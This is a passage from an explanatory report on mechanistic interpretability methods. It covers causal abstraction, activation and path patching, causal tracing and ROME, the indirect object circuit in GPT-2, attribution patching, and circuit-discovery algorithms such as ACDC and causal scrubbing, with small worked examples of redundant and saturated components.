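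The definition from Geiger and colleagues therefore counts only interventions that set whole groups. It also allows partial value maps, in which some combinations of values in a group have no translation, whereas Beckers and Halpern required a translation for every combination. Partial maps suit the way researchers construct alignments. Researchers run the network on an input, record the values in the group, and map them to the value that the algorithm's variable has on the same input, so combinations that no input produces have no translation. If two inputs produce the same values in the group but different values of the algorithm's variable, no map can be right and the alignment fails.

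### Marginalisation, variable merge and value merge

Any alignment is a combination of three operations, as Geiger and colleagues prove:

- **Marginalisation** removes variables and connects their parents directly to their children. Removing L1 from the adding network changes the output's rule from L1 + L3 to *x*₃ + L3.
- **Variable merge** turns a group of variables into one variable, whose values are all the combinations of values in the group.
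- **Value merge** treats several values of a variable as one.

They apply all three to a hand-designed network that receives two pairs of shapes and decides whether the pairs match, meaning that the shapes are equal in both pairs or unequal in both. The algorithm checks whether the shapes in each pair are equal, then compares the two answers. In the alignment, four neurons in the first hidden layer represent the answer for one pair, and another four represent the answer for the other. Marginalisation removes the second hidden layer, variable merge combines each set of four neurons into one variable, and value merge reduces each variable's many possible values to true and false.

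The philosophical case for value merge comes from Stephen Yablo, who imagined a pigeon trained to peck at anything red. The pigeon pecks at a crimson target, but it would have pecked at a scarlet one too, so saying that the target's being crimson caused the peck wrongly suggests that the shade made a difference. Yablo holds that a cause should be proportional to its effect, so it should include the details that make a difference and leave out those that don't. A value merge that combines all shades of red gives a variable at the right level of detail for this pigeon. For a pigeon trained to peck only at crimson, the same merge would lose the distinction between crimson and other reds, which determines whether it pecks.

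The cholesterol model fails for this reason. It treats all pairs of LDL and HDL levels with the same sum as one value, although they have different effects on heart disease. Merging LDL and HDL into one variable would be harmless if each pair remained a separate value.

One published illustration of the three operations fails in the same way. Geiger and colleagues consider a network that returns the larger of two positive numbers. Its three hidden neurons hold *x*₁ − *x*₂, *x*₂ − *x*₁ and *x*₁ + *x*₂, with negative values replaced by 0. The output is half their sum. On (5, 3) the neurons hold 2, 0 and 8, and the output is 5. Geiger and colleagues remove the third neuron, merge the other two, and reduce their values to a yes-or-no variable for whether *x*₁ is at least as large as *x*₂. The high-level model then returns *x*₁ for yes and *x*₂ for no, which is correct on every input.

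However, the two levels disagree under intervention. If the network runs on (5, 3) but its first two neurons are given their values from (3, 5), which are 0 and 2, the output is (0 + 2 + 8)/2, or 5. In the high-level model, the same intervention sets the variable to "no", so the model returns *x*₂, which is 3. The network adds the gap between the numbers to their sum and halves the result, rather than choosing between them, and the gap is 2 in either order. A value merge that kept the size of the gap but dropped its direction would give a correct abstraction.

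### Approximate abstraction

A trained network will rarely match a simple algorithm exactly. Climate science has the same problem. *Approximate Causal Abstraction* (Beckers, Eberhardt and Halpern, 2019) discusses a model of El Niño, the periodic warming of the equatorial Pacific, that Chalupka and colleagues learned from wind speeds and sea temperatures at many points on a grid. The high-level model has one variable for wind and one for temperature, and one value of the temperature variable corresponds to El Niño. It predicts the wind's effect on temperature only roughly, but a scientist may still find it useful.

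To measure how good an approximation is, Geiger and colleagues ask the researcher to choose a distance measure for high-level states, a probability for each intervention, and a statistic, such as the average, to summarise the results. Interchange intervention accuracy, the usual score in experiments on networks, is one case of this approach, in which the states are compared by whether their outputs agree and the results are averaged.

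The choice of statistic can matter a great deal. One of their examples compares the last digit of a sum with the sum of the last digits. For 12 + 13 both are 5, but for 17 + 18 the first is 5 and the second is 15. The two quantities differ by 10 when the last digits carry, which happens for 45 of the 100 possible pairs of digits, and are otherwise equal, so the average error over all 100 pairs is 4.5. Beckers and colleagues use the largest error, which here would be 10. If the chosen probabilities covered only sums that don't carry, both the average and the largest error would be 0. A rare intervention on which the two models disagree completely has little effect on the average, and the interventions that reveal a backup component may be of that kind.

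### Redundant and idle members of a group

The derivation below, which is original to this report, applies the definitions from Geiger and colleagues to two small networks to find out how the theory treats a component when another component duplicates its work.

In both networks the input *x* is 0 or 1, and two units, A₁ and A₂, each copy it. The output of network 1 is A₁ OR A₂. The output of network 2 is A₁, so A₂ has no effect on it. The proposed algorithm copies *x* to one intermediate variable, M, and then copies M to the output.

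Let M stand for A₁ and A₂ together. M is 0 when both units are 0 and 1 when both are 1. No input makes the units differ, so the value map doesn't need to assign a value of M to mixed pairs.

| A₁ and A₂ set to | M | Algorithm's output | Network 1's output | Network 2's output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 and 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 1 and 0 | no value | no prediction | 1 | 1 |
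| 0 and 1 | no value | no prediction | 1 | 0 |

Only the first two rows count, and the algorithm agrees with both networks there, so it is a constructive abstraction of both under the same alignment. The networks differ only in the last row, where the algorithm makes no prediction. A₂ belongs to a group that passes the test in both networks, although it can affect the output in only one of them. For the same reason, S could stand for L2 and L3 together in the adding network, and the alignment would pass despite the zero weight on L2. A valid abstraction shows that a group as a whole carries a variable, but not which members of the group matter.

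Beckers and Halpern's stricter rule, which requires every combination to have a translation, would distinguish the networks. M would have to equal A₁ OR A₂ in network 1 and A₁ in network 2. But a researcher would have to try the mixed pairs to discover which map is correct.

A researcher can also learn more by shrinking the group. Let M stand for a single unit, and marginalise the other:

| M stands for | Network 1 | Network 2 |
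|---|---|---|
| A₁ and A₂ | Passes | Passes |
| A₁ only | Fails: the output is A₁ OR *x* | Passes: the output is A₁ |
| A₂ only | Fails: the output is A₂ OR *x* | Fails: the output is *x* |

In network 1, neither unit passes alone. If *x* is 1 and A₁ is set to 0, the algorithm predicts an output of 0, but A₂ keeps the network's output at 1. In network 2, only A₁ passes alone.

This suggests a minimality check, under which a group counts as the carrier of a variable only if it passes and no smaller group within it does. The check selects both units in network 1 and only A₁ in network 2. It has the same purpose as condition AC3 in Halpern's definition of a cause, which removes unnecessary members from a set of causes.

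An approximate score makes the result less clear. With two inputs and two possible settings for a unit, there are four tests. In network 1, A₁ alone agrees with the algorithm on three of them, failing only when *x* is 1 and A₁ is set to 0. In network 2, A₂ alone agrees on the two tests in which the new value equals the old one. A researcher who accepted any score above 0.7 would conclude that A₁ by itself carries M in network 1, and could conclude the same about A₂ in that network.

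Dropping members one at a time is also not enough to show that a group is minimal. Suppose three units copy *x* and the output is A₁ + A₂ − A₃. All three together pass and every pair fails, so the group of three looks minimal. But A₁ passes alone because A₂ and A₃ cancel, and A₂ passes alone because A₁ and A₃ cancel. A full check has to try every smaller group, and a group of 20 neurons contains 1,048,574 of them. In this example, A₁ and A₂ are each a minimal group on their own. A₃ belongs to neither, though changing it changes the output. So a minimal group needs each of its members to pass, but a unit outside it may also affect the output.

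Another drawback of the minimality check is that it distinguishes the two networks only by making A₁ and A₂ differ, which no input does. Someone who distrusts zero ablation because it creates unnatural states has the same reason to distrust this check. The problem also arises when two inputs to a network are always equal, because one cannot tell from ordinary data which of them the network uses.

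Another approach lets the high-level model represent interventions on part of a group. Zhang (2024), in *Causal Abstraction in Model Interpretability*, describes one such proposal, by Massidda and colleagues, that uses "soft" interventions. A soft intervention replaces a variable's rule with another rule rather than with a constant. If M equals A₁ OR A₂, setting A₁ to 0 in network 1 leaves M dependent on *x* through A₂, and a soft intervention on M can express that. This extends the theory to more interventions, though researchers would still have to carry them out to learn which units matter.

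### Choosing the variables

So far the units have been given in advance. *Comparing Across Possible Worlds*, a blog post in a series on choosing between rival circuits, objects that structural causal models require us to pick the variables first, but the meaningful units of a language model are unknown and spread across many neurons. The post suggests using causal spaces instead, because they define causal effects on events and subspaces without a fixed list of variables.

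*Products, Abstractions and Inclusions of Causal Spaces* (2024) develops abstraction for that framework, which starts from probabilities and "causal kernels" that describe what happens after an intervention, rather than deriving them from equations. One map between two spaces also determines how the kernels translate, whereas Rubenstein and colleagues need a separate map for interventions. The paper presents this as an advantage, but it is less of one over Beckers and Halpern, who also derive the intervention map ω from τ.

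Defenders of causal models reply that an alignment need not use neurons as its variables, and that researchers can search for better ones. Geiger and colleagues describe a network that computes *x*₁ AND *x*₂ with two hidden neurons, which hold the inputs after a rotation by 20 degrees. On the input (1, 0), the neurons' values are about 0.94 and −0.34. Neither neuron holds *x*₁ or *x*₂, so no grouping of neurons aligns with the two inputs separately. Rotating the coordinates back by 20 degrees gives two new variables that hold *x*₁ and *x*₂ exactly. The rotated model is an exact transformation of the original, because a rotation loses no information. An intervention on one of the new variables changes both neurons but not the other new variable.

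In practice, nobody knows the angle beforehand. Zhang describes how researchers propose a high-level model and then search for the alignment under which the network best matches it. Later work uses learned parameters instead of brute force for this search. This answers the objection for the low-level variables, but the researcher still has to supply the algorithm's variables and decide which changes of coordinates the search may consider.

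Geiger and colleagues define structural causal models in a way that allows cycles, and they abstract a sorting procedure into a cyclic model that has every sorted list as a solution. The post's further objection, that structural causal models don't allow cycles, is therefore true of the acyclic models common in research on circuits but not of this definition.

### The compositional reformulation

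Lorenz and Tull (2026), in *Causal and Compositional Abstraction*, restate the theory in the language of category theory, the mathematics of how processes combine. They describe a model as a diagram of connected processes together with a set of queries, such as what the output will be if one sets a certain variable. An abstraction links the queries of two models so that translating between the models before or after a query gives the same result. Exact transformation, constructive abstraction and alignments with rotated coordinates are special cases.

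Most earlier definitions start from a particular low-level intervention, such as setting A₁ and A₂ to 1, and translate it upwards. Lorenz and Tull argue that constructive abstraction more naturally goes downwards, from high-level queries to low-level ones. The high-level query "set M", with no value specified, corresponds to the low-level query "set A₁ and A₂", and the two must agree whatever values are filled in.

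Lorenz and Tull define a constructive abstraction as one where the two levels agree for all values of a group. In an interchange abstraction, they need to agree only for values that the network itself produces on some input. Suppose M equals A₁ OR A₂ in both of the small networks above. The algorithm is then a constructive abstraction of network 1 but only an interchange abstraction of network 2, where setting A₁ to 0 and A₂ to 1 makes M equal to 1 and the output 0. Experiments that patch in a group's values from ordinary inputs test only for interchange abstraction, so they would not detect this difference.

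Lorenz and Tull also introduce a stronger relation, mechanism-level abstraction. Constructive abstraction compares only the results of interventions, but mechanism-level abstraction also requires each rule in the algorithm to correspond to a particular part of the network's computation. Translating that part's inputs and then applying the rule must give the same result as running the part and then translating its output. Lorenz and Tull prove which conditions on the grouping of variables make this correspondence possible, but leave open how often typical abstractions meet those conditions.

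Even this stronger relation does not appear to exclude idle units. In network 2, M can stand for both units and take its value from A₁. The step that copies *x* to A₁ and A₂ then corresponds to the algorithm's first rule, and the step that reads A₁ corresponds to its second, even though the group includes the idle unit A₂. To exclude A₂, one would have to add minimality as a separate requirement.

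## Experiments that change one component at a time

An alignment can pass its tests even if some of its units contribute nothing. To find out which units matter, a researcher has to change them separately. An early experiment of this kind tested which components of a language model contribute to its gender bias.

### Gender bias in GPT-2

In *Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP*, Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues (2020) studied how OpenAI's GPT-2 models continue sentences such as "The nurse said that". They measured bias as the probability of the pronoun that goes against the stereotype, divided by the probability of the one that fits it. In one example, "he" has a probability of 3.1% and "she" 22.4%, a ratio of about 0.14. Changing "nurse" to "man" raises the ratio to 13.1. The increase is 92.6 times the original ratio, and they call this the total effect of changing the word.

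Causal mediation analysis measures how much of such an effect passes through one component. Vig and colleagues ran the "nurse" sentence again but gave one component the value it takes in the "man" sentence. They call the resulting change an indirect effect of the word, which is the same as the total effect of the component. To measure the direct effect, they ran the "man" sentence and held the component at its "nurse" value.

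The neuron experiments used 2,873 sentences, made from 17 templates and 169 professions. The attention-head experiments used longer sentences, such as "The nurse examined the farmer for injuries because she", and compared the continuations "was caring" and "was screaming". In GPT-2 small, a search found 10 heads that had as much effect when changed together as all 144. The first six it selected were in layers 4 and 5. Among neurons, the largest effects came from the word embeddings and the first layer. The two sets of experiments used different sentences, so this difference in layers may reflect the task as well as the type of component.

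The other 134 heads may still have effects. Many heads reduced the effect, so ten heads that increase it can match the total while the effects of the others cancel out.

Vig and colleagues also compared the effect of changing all the heads at once with the sum of their separate effects. The two differed by between 0.7% and 11.3%, depending on the model and dataset. If many heads had been redundant, so that changing any one of them produced the shared effect, the sum would have been much larger than the joint effect. The close match is therefore evidence against widespread redundancy among heads on this task, although heads that strengthen one another's effects could have hidden some redundancy.

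### Tracing and editing facts

Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, looked for where a model recalls facts. Their method, causal tracing, is a form of denoising. The clean prompt might be "The Space Needle is in downtown", which the model completes with "Seattle". For the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle". They then repeat the noisy run with the vector from the clean run restored at one token and one layer, and record how far the probability of "Seattle" recovers.

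The experiment used 1,000 facts and GPT-2 XL, which has 1.5 billion parameters. On average, the noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points. Restoring one vector recovered up to 8.7 points, with the largest effect at layer 15 and the last token of the subject. At that token, restoring MLP outputs recovered up to 6.6 points, while restoring attention outputs recovered at most 1.6.

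In another test, Meng and colleagues restored a vector but kept the outputs of the later MLPs at that token fixed at their noisy values. Restoring vectors in the lowest layers then no longer had an effect, while restoring those in higher layers still had most of its effect. They concluded that MLPs in the middle layers recall facts about the subject, and that attention in later layers copies the result to the end of the prompt.

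ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) tests this conclusion by editing the model. It treats the output matrix of an MLP as a memory that returns a stored value for each key. ROME finds the key for "Space Needle", searches for a value that makes the model answer "Paris", and changes the matrix to link the two while disturbing other stored pairs as little as possible. On a benchmark of 10,000 facts, the edited model gave the new answer 99.8% of the time.

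Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested the expectation that if tracing shows where a fact is stored, it also shows where to edit it. They used 652 facts in GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. They found that many of the facts traced to layers outside the range that ROME and a related method usually edit. For each fact, they compared the tracing effect at a layer with the success of a ROME edit at the same layer. The correlation was −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer explained 94.7% of the variation in editing success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

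ROME scored above 96% at every layer Hase and colleagues tested except the last, leaving little variation for tracing to predict. But they also tried four editing methods on five tasks, including erasing a fact and strengthening it. In these tests, the choice of layer explained 58.5% of the variation in scores on average, and tracing added at most 3.2 percentage points. Tracing helped most on a task designed to resemble it, in which the edited model has to give the right answer to the noisy prompt.

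Hase and colleagues suggest that many layers could store a given fact, that only some do, and that editing a different layer can override them. Meng and colleagues had already conjectured that any middle MLP layer could store a fact equally well. A successful edit, like a positive intervention, therefore shows that a layer can produce an answer, but not that it produced the original one. For the same reason, the mismatch between tracing and editing results doesn't show that the traces were wrong. Hase and colleagues still credit tracing with revealing the importance of the subject's last token, where ROME edits work better on average than at other tokens.

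*What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (2024) reports that ROME's edits carry over poorly to reversed or synonymous versions of the edited statement. An edit may therefore change the link between particular words without changing a fact in any broader sense.

### The indirect object task

Many later studies use the indirect object identification (IOI) task from *Interpretability in the Wild* (Wang, Variengien and colleagues, 2022). The prompt is an unfinished sentence such as "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", and the right answer is "Mary". On 100,000 such prompts, GPT-2 small preferred the right name 99.3% of the time, with an average logit difference of 3.56.

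A simple algorithm solves the task: list the names, discard any that appears twice, and output the one that is left. To find the attention heads that implement it, Wang and colleagues worked backwards from the output using path patching. They run the original prompt but replace one head's output with its value on a similar sentence containing three unrelated names. They let the change reach a chosen destination through the residual stream and the MLPs, but not through other attention heads. When the destination is the logits, this measures the head's direct effect, which here includes any effect that passes through the MLPs.

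Three heads had large positive effects on the logit difference: 9.6, 9.9 and 10.0, where 9.6 means head 6 in layer 9. Wang and colleagues call them name movers. On average, the name movers gave 0.59 of their attention to the right name. To check that these heads copy names in general, the researchers calculated what each head would output if it attended only to a given name. That name was among the five highest-scoring tokens in more than 95% of cases, compared with less than 20% for an average head. Heads 10.7 and 11.10 instead lower the score of the name they attend to.

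Next they used the name movers as the destination and found four heads, 7.3, 7.9, 8.6 and 8.10, that steer the name movers away from "John". These are called S-inhibition heads, where S stands for the subject of the sentence. When they used the S-inhibition heads as the destination, they found heads that are active at the second "John" and signal that the name has occurred before.

This account predicts that the model will do worse if both names are repeated. When Wang and colleagues added a sentence that mentioned Mary again, the model preferred "John" 23.4% of the time, up from 0.7%. When they added a mention of John instead, it did so 0.4% of the time. The result supports the account without relying on changes to activations, although they concede that someone could have found such prompts by trial and error.

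Testing components one at a time can also be misleading on this task. When any one MLP after the first was ablated, the model still performed well, but when all of them were ablated together, it could not do the task. Single ablations alone would have suggested that only the first MLP mattered. When Wang and colleagues ablated all three name movers at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because backup heads took over.

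### Replacement values, metrics and prompts

Wang and colleagues used mean ablation because zero ablation gave noisy results. They averaged over sentences with three different names instead of IOI prompts. Every IOI prompt contains a repeated name, so averaging over those prompts would preserve much of the signal from a head that signals the repetition. They also averaged within each template, so that a given position always had the same grammatical role.

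Heimersheim and Nanda treat causal tracing as another name for activation patching, but the way one corrupts the prompt can change the result. Using GPT-2 XL and 145 pairs of factual prompts, Zhang and Nanda compared adding random noise, as in causal tracing, with swapping the subject for a similar one, such as "The Colosseum" for "The Eiffel Tower". With noise, the effects of the MLPs had a clear peak around layer 16, two to five times as high as the barely visible peak with swapped subjects.

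They then tried to rediscover the IOI heads by patching one head at a time. They counted a head as detected if its effect was at least two standard deviations from the average head's effect. The table gives some of the results.

| Corruption and metric | Name movers | S-inhibition heads | Negative name movers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swap, probability | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 2 |
| Noise, probability | 0 of 3 | 2 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
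| Swap, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |
| Noise, logit difference | 1 of 3 | 3 of 4 | 2 of 2 |

None of these combinations found more than one of the three name movers, the heads with the largest positive direct effects. Zhang and Nanda conclude that fully describing the circuit requires path patching and much manual inspection. When names were swapped, the probability metric missed one of the two negative name movers, which the logit difference detected.

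Zhang and Nanda suspect that noise disrupts the network's usual mechanisms. Head 0.10 normally helps with the task by detecting the repeated name, but in the noise experiments it appeared to hurt performance. Its normal attention pattern largely disappeared under noise, so the measurement is weak evidence about its usual role. Zhang and Nanda recommend swapped prompts for this reason, though they don't claim that results obtained with noise are illusory. On some arithmetic tasks, swapping prompts gave sharper peaks than adding noise.

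Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, propose a different replacement value, the constant that makes the ablated model perform as well as possible on average. Suppose a component's value is −1 on half the prompts and 1 on the other half, and the next layer squares it. The result is always 1. Zero ablation and mean ablation both set the component to 0, which changes the result to 0 and makes the component look important. Optimal ablation sets it to 1 or −1, so the result stays 1.

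This method uses the constant that minimizes average loss, so the measured damage from ablating a component is never greater than with zero or mean ablation on the same data. Li and Janson report that it also leads to smaller circuits with lower loss. However, the constant need not be a value that the component takes in a normal run.

### Attribution patching

In practice, as *PatchLens* notes, researchers sweep across many layers, positions and pairs of prompts. Each patch needs its own run, which becomes expensive in a large model. Attribution patching replaces these runs with an estimate based on gradients. The gradient is the rate at which the output score changes as an activation moves slightly from its current value. One backward pass, the calculation normally used in training, gives the gradients for all components at once. The estimate is then:

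estimated effect = gradient × (new activation − old activation)

This is a first-order estimate, so it assumes that the output keeps changing at the same rate all the way to the new value. It can fail if, for example, the output depends on an activation *a* by the rule output = min(1, *a*).

| Change in *a* | True effect | Gradient at the start | Estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 to 0.5 | −0.3 | 1 | −0.3 |
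| 3 to 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 to 3 | +1 | 1 | +3 |

When *a* is 3, the output is saturated, meaning that small changes in *a* don't change it. The estimate is therefore zero, although removing the component would remove the whole output. An estimate that starts from 0 is three times too large.

Attention saturates in a similar way. If a head splits its attention between two tokens and one scores 10 higher than the other, the higher-scoring token receives 99.995% of the attention. Reversing the gap would move nearly all the attention to the other token, but the first-order estimate predicts a shift of less than 0.1 percentage points.

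*AtP* (2024) identifies saturated attention as one cause of missed components, and corrects for it by recomputing the attention exactly and using gradients only for the later steps. Components can also be missed when large positive and negative effects nearly cancel in the gradient, so the paper randomly drops some of the terms during the backward pass to break up the cancellation. It also recommends patching random groups of the components that received low estimates, to put a statistical limit on how large the missed effects could be.

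Zhang and Wang (2026), in *When Attribution Patching Lies*, trace most of attribution patching's error to how the rest of the network responds downstream, rather than to nonlinearity at the patched component. Across three model families, the curvature of the whole network's response was 2 to 66 times that of the component alone, and the two were almost uncorrelated. They therefore add a second-order term that measures how the gradient changes along the direction of the patch. For large patches, they divide the change into several steps and recalculate at each one. Using five steps reduced the error by up to 82% on Llama-3.1-8B.

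In the saturated example, the second-order term at 3 is also zero, so a single correction would not help. The four-step method uses the gradients at 3, 2.25, 1.5 and 0.75. Only the last gradient is nonzero, so the estimate becomes −0.75, closer to the true −1. Zhang and Wang recommend correcting only components whose second-order term is large relative to the first estimate, and they always flag components whose estimate is exactly zero.

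Even a perfect correction would only reproduce the result of patching one component at a time, so it would still miss a component that a backup fully replaces.

### Activations outside the normal range

An intervention can also mislead by putting a network into a state that no ordinary input produces. In *Addressing Divergent Representations from Causal Interventions on Neural Networks*, Grant, Han and colleagues (2025) tested how common such states are. They note that some experiments multiply a feature's value by as much as 15.

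Even values taken from normal runs can form an unusual combination. Suppose the normal values of two neurons fill a disc of radius 1 around zero. The points (1, 0) and (0, 1) are both in the disc, but patching the first neuron's value from (1, 0) into (0, 1) gives (1, 1), which is outside it, about 1.41 from the centre. Grant and colleagues prove that, among convex shapes, only a box aligned with the neurons' axes avoids this problem.

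They then examined three methods in language models with 7 or 8 billion parameters:

- Mean-difference patching adds the average difference between two classes of input to an activation.
- A sparse autoencoder replaces an activation with its own reconstruction.
- A learned alignment finds directions that correspond to an algorithm's variables, and swaps the values along those directions between inputs.

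For each method, they used the earth mover's distance to compare the altered activations with the normal ones they were meant to match. This is the average distance the points in one set would have to move to turn it into the other. With all three methods, the distance was greater than in a baseline comparison between normal activations.

Grant and colleagues stress that an unusual activation doesn't necessarily make a conclusion wrong. If the next layer gives a direction zero weight, changes along it cannot affect anything later. Setting L2 in the adding network to 1,000 would be harmless in this sense. A patch is also harmless if the next layer uses only the sign of a value and the patch leaves the sign unchanged. Whether a change is harmless also depends on the claim, since a change with no effect on the output can still invalidate a claim about an intermediate step.

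One example of a misleading result comes from a small network with three hidden units, which assigns an input to class A if the sum of the units is above zero. Each class has two inputs. The researcher adds the average difference between the classes to the class B inputs to test whether this direction determines the class.

| Input | Unit 1 | Unit 2 | Unit 3 | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, first | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |
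| A, second | 0 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
| B, first | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, second | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| B, first, patched | 0 | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| B, second, patched | 0.25 | 0 | 0 | 0.25 |

Patching changes the classification of both inputs to class A. For the first input, the change happens through unit 3, which is inactive on all four normal inputs. Only the second change uses a unit that is active for class A in normal runs. Someone who looked only at the output could not distinguish the two cases. Both would seem to confirm the hypothesis, and they might wrongly conclude that unit 3 helps recognise class A.

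The patch can also have a side effect that appears only in some contexts. Grant and colleagues add a third class, C, and a value that represents the context. When this value is 0.5, the first patched input still gives class A. When it is 0.8, the same patched input gives class C, although no unpatched input would at that value. A researcher who tested only the first context would miss the side effect.

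Their remedy for learned alignments is to penalise an alignment during training if its interventions produce activations far from a normal average. They compute this average separately for each intervention, using normal activations from inputs on which the algorithm's variables already have the intended values. In a language model with 7 billion parameters, a small penalty brought the altered activations closer to normal ones without lowering interchange intervention accuracy. In a small artificial task, training the alignment on a version of this penalty alone, instead of on the network's behaviour, reduced the earth mover's distance from 0.032 to 0.007, while accuracy stayed above 99%. The resulting alignments also worked better on classes they had not been trained on.

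Grant and colleagues acknowledge that smaller deviations do not guarantee that an intervention avoids silent units like unit 3. The penalty also reduces both harmless and harmful deviations, and they have no general method for telling the two apart. They recommend that researchers report how far their interventions push activations from the normal range and repeat the experiments in different contexts.

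## Experiments that test sets of components together

Redundant components can hide one another's effects, as the backup heads did on the IOI task. Wang and colleagues therefore proposed three criteria for judging a whole circuit, two of which compare the effects of removing sets of heads.

### Faithfulness, completeness and minimality

Let M be the full network and C the proposed circuit, which for IOI has 26 attention heads. F(C) is the average logit difference when researchers mean-ablate every head outside C. C∖K stands for C with the set of heads K removed as well. The criteria are:

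- **Faithfulness:** |F(M) − F(C)| is small.
- **Completeness:** |F(C∖K) − F(M∖K)| is small for every subset K of C.
- **Minimality:** for every head *v* in C, there is a set K of other heads in C for which |F(C∖(K ∪ {*v*})) − F(C∖K)| is large.

Wang and colleagues explain the role of K with a network that runs two identical chains of components, C₁ and C₂, and combines their results with an OR gate. A circuit that contains only C₁ is faithful, but it is incomplete. If K is all of C₁, removing K from both the circuit and the network leaves the circuit empty, so it fails, while the network still succeeds because it has C₂. The minimality test also has to use K. In the circuit that contains both chains, removing one component of C₁ changes nothing until one also removes C₂, so without K the test would reject every component.

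The IOI circuit kept 87% of the network's logit difference of 3.56, leaving a faithfulness gap of 0.46. A smaller circuit without the backup heads and the negative name movers was more faithful, with a gap of only 0.1, but removing whole classes of heads showed that it was far less complete.

A set of 26 heads has 67,108,864 subsets, too many to test. Wang and colleagues tried random subsets, whole classes of heads, and subsets built one head at a time to maximize the mismatch. The random subsets and the classes gave small mismatches for the full circuit. The subsets built one head at a time gave mismatches of up to 3.09, or 87% of the original logit difference, so the circuit is not complete. The circuit did better on minimality, but the threshold was low. Each head only had to change the result by at least 1% of the original logit difference for some choice of K, and every head did.

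### Automated search

Wang and colleagues found their circuit by hand. Conmy, Mavor-Parker and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Automated Circuit Discovery for Mechanistic Interpretability*, automated the search with an algorithm called ACDC (Automatic Circuit DisCovery). It tests edges, which are the connections through which one component's output reaches another:

1. Start with the full network and work backwards from the output.
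2. At each component, take one incoming edge and replace the value it carries with the value from a corrupted prompt. Edges removed earlier keep their corrupted values.
3. Measure how much further the predictions move from those of the intact network. The measure is KL divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are the same.
4. If the increase is below a chosen threshold, remove the edge permanently. Otherwise, restore it.

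One test of ACDC (Automatic Circuit Discovery) used prompts such as "The war lasted from 1517 to 15", which GPT-2 small completes with a number above 17. ACDC kept 68 of the model's roughly 32,000 edges, all of which earlier researchers had found by hand. ACDC was less reliable on the indirect object identification (IOI) task. It missed the negative name mover heads when it used the logit difference as its measure, and with KL divergence it found them only at very small thresholds. On another task, the order in which ACDC tested the edges affected the result.

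Conmy and colleagues also ran ACDC on networks whose weights they had scrambled, which removed the behaviour and left no circuit to find. ACDC did much worse on these than on trained networks, as it should. Two competing methods partly succeeded on the scrambled networks when they used zero ablation, which suggests they are more prone to find circuits that don't exist.

ACDC needs a separate run for every edge it tests. Edge attribution patching (EAP) applies attribution patching to edges, so it can estimate the effects of all edges with two forward passes and one backward pass. A more accurate version, EAP-IG, averages the gradients at several points between the corrupted and the clean input. Other methods, such as EdgePruning, give each edge an adjustable weight and train the weights to preserve the model's predictions with as few edges as possible.

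### Causal scrubbing

ACDC tests whether an edge matters but not what information it carries. Causal scrubbing, which Lawrence Chan and colleagues at Redwood Research introduced in 2022, tests both. The researcher first writes down a hypothesis about what each component represents. For each input, the method then replaces every component's value with the value it takes on another input, chosen at random from those that are equivalent for that component under the hypothesis. If a component is irrelevant under the hypothesis, its replacement value can come from any input.

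In the adding network, whose output is L1 + (0 × L2) + L3, the correct hypothesis is that L1 carries *x*₃, L3 carries *x*₁ + *x*₂, and L2 is irrelevant. On the input (1, 3, 5), the output is 9. One possible set of replacements is:

| Neuron | What must stay the same | Replacement input | New value |
|---|---|---|---|
| L1 | *x*₃ = 5 | (6, 0, 5) | 5 |
| L2 | Nothing | (8, 2, 1) | 10 |
| L3 | *x*₁ + *x*₂ = 4 | (2, 2, 7) | 4 |

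The output is still 9. Now suppose the hypothesis is that L3 carries only *x*₁. The method may then take L3's value from the input (1, 6, 2), where it is 7, and the output becomes 12.

A drop in performance means that the network distinguishes between inputs that the hypothesis treats as equivalent. The absence of a drop is weaker evidence, because the test detects only whether a hypothesis leaves out information that matters. A hypothesis that L2 also carries *x*₁ + *x*₂ would pass even though L2 doesn't matter.

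Causal scrubbing also treats every path from input to output separately, because a component may play different roles on different paths. The number of paths grows exponentially with the number of layers, and Conmy and colleagues consider the method impractical for even somewhat complicated hypotheses. They describe ACDC as searching a simple class of causal scrubbing hypotheses, in which a kept edge always retains its own value and all removed edges take their values from the same second prompt.

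That restriction matters for an OR gate. Suppose A₁ and A₂ both copy an input *x*, which is equally likely to be 0 or 1, and the hypothesis is that only A₁ matters. Causal scrubbing gives A₂ a random value. The output is still right when *x* is 1 but wrong half the time when *x* is 0, so the method detects an error on a quarter of all trials. An ACDC run in which *x* is 1 on every clean prompt and 0 on every corrupted prompt would detect no errors.

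### AND, OR and ADDER gates

Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, analyse which edges different searches can find. They build a one-layer transformer in which two heads, A₁ and A₂, feed a unit that acts as an AND gate, an OR gate or an ADDER gate, which sums its inputs. Both heads are on in the normal run and off in the altered run. In the ADDER, A₁ contributes 1 and A₂ 1.5. The table gives the output when one head is switched off in the normal run (noising) or on in the altered run (denoising).

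| Gate | Normal run | A₁ off | A₂ off | Altered run | A₁ on | A₂ on |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AND | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| OR | 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| ADDER | 2.5 | 1.5 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1.5 |

The first two rows match the earlier example with logic gates. Noising and denoising both detect the ADDER, but noising misses the OR gate because the other head is still on, and denoising misses the AND gate because the other head is still off.

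A greedy search such as ACDC does slightly better than this. With noising, it removes A₁ from the OR gate because doing so doesn't change the output. With A₁ off, removing A₂ lowers the output from 1 to 0, so the search keeps A₂. If it had started with A₂, it would have kept A₁. EAP finds neither head, because it estimates the effect of each with the other still on.

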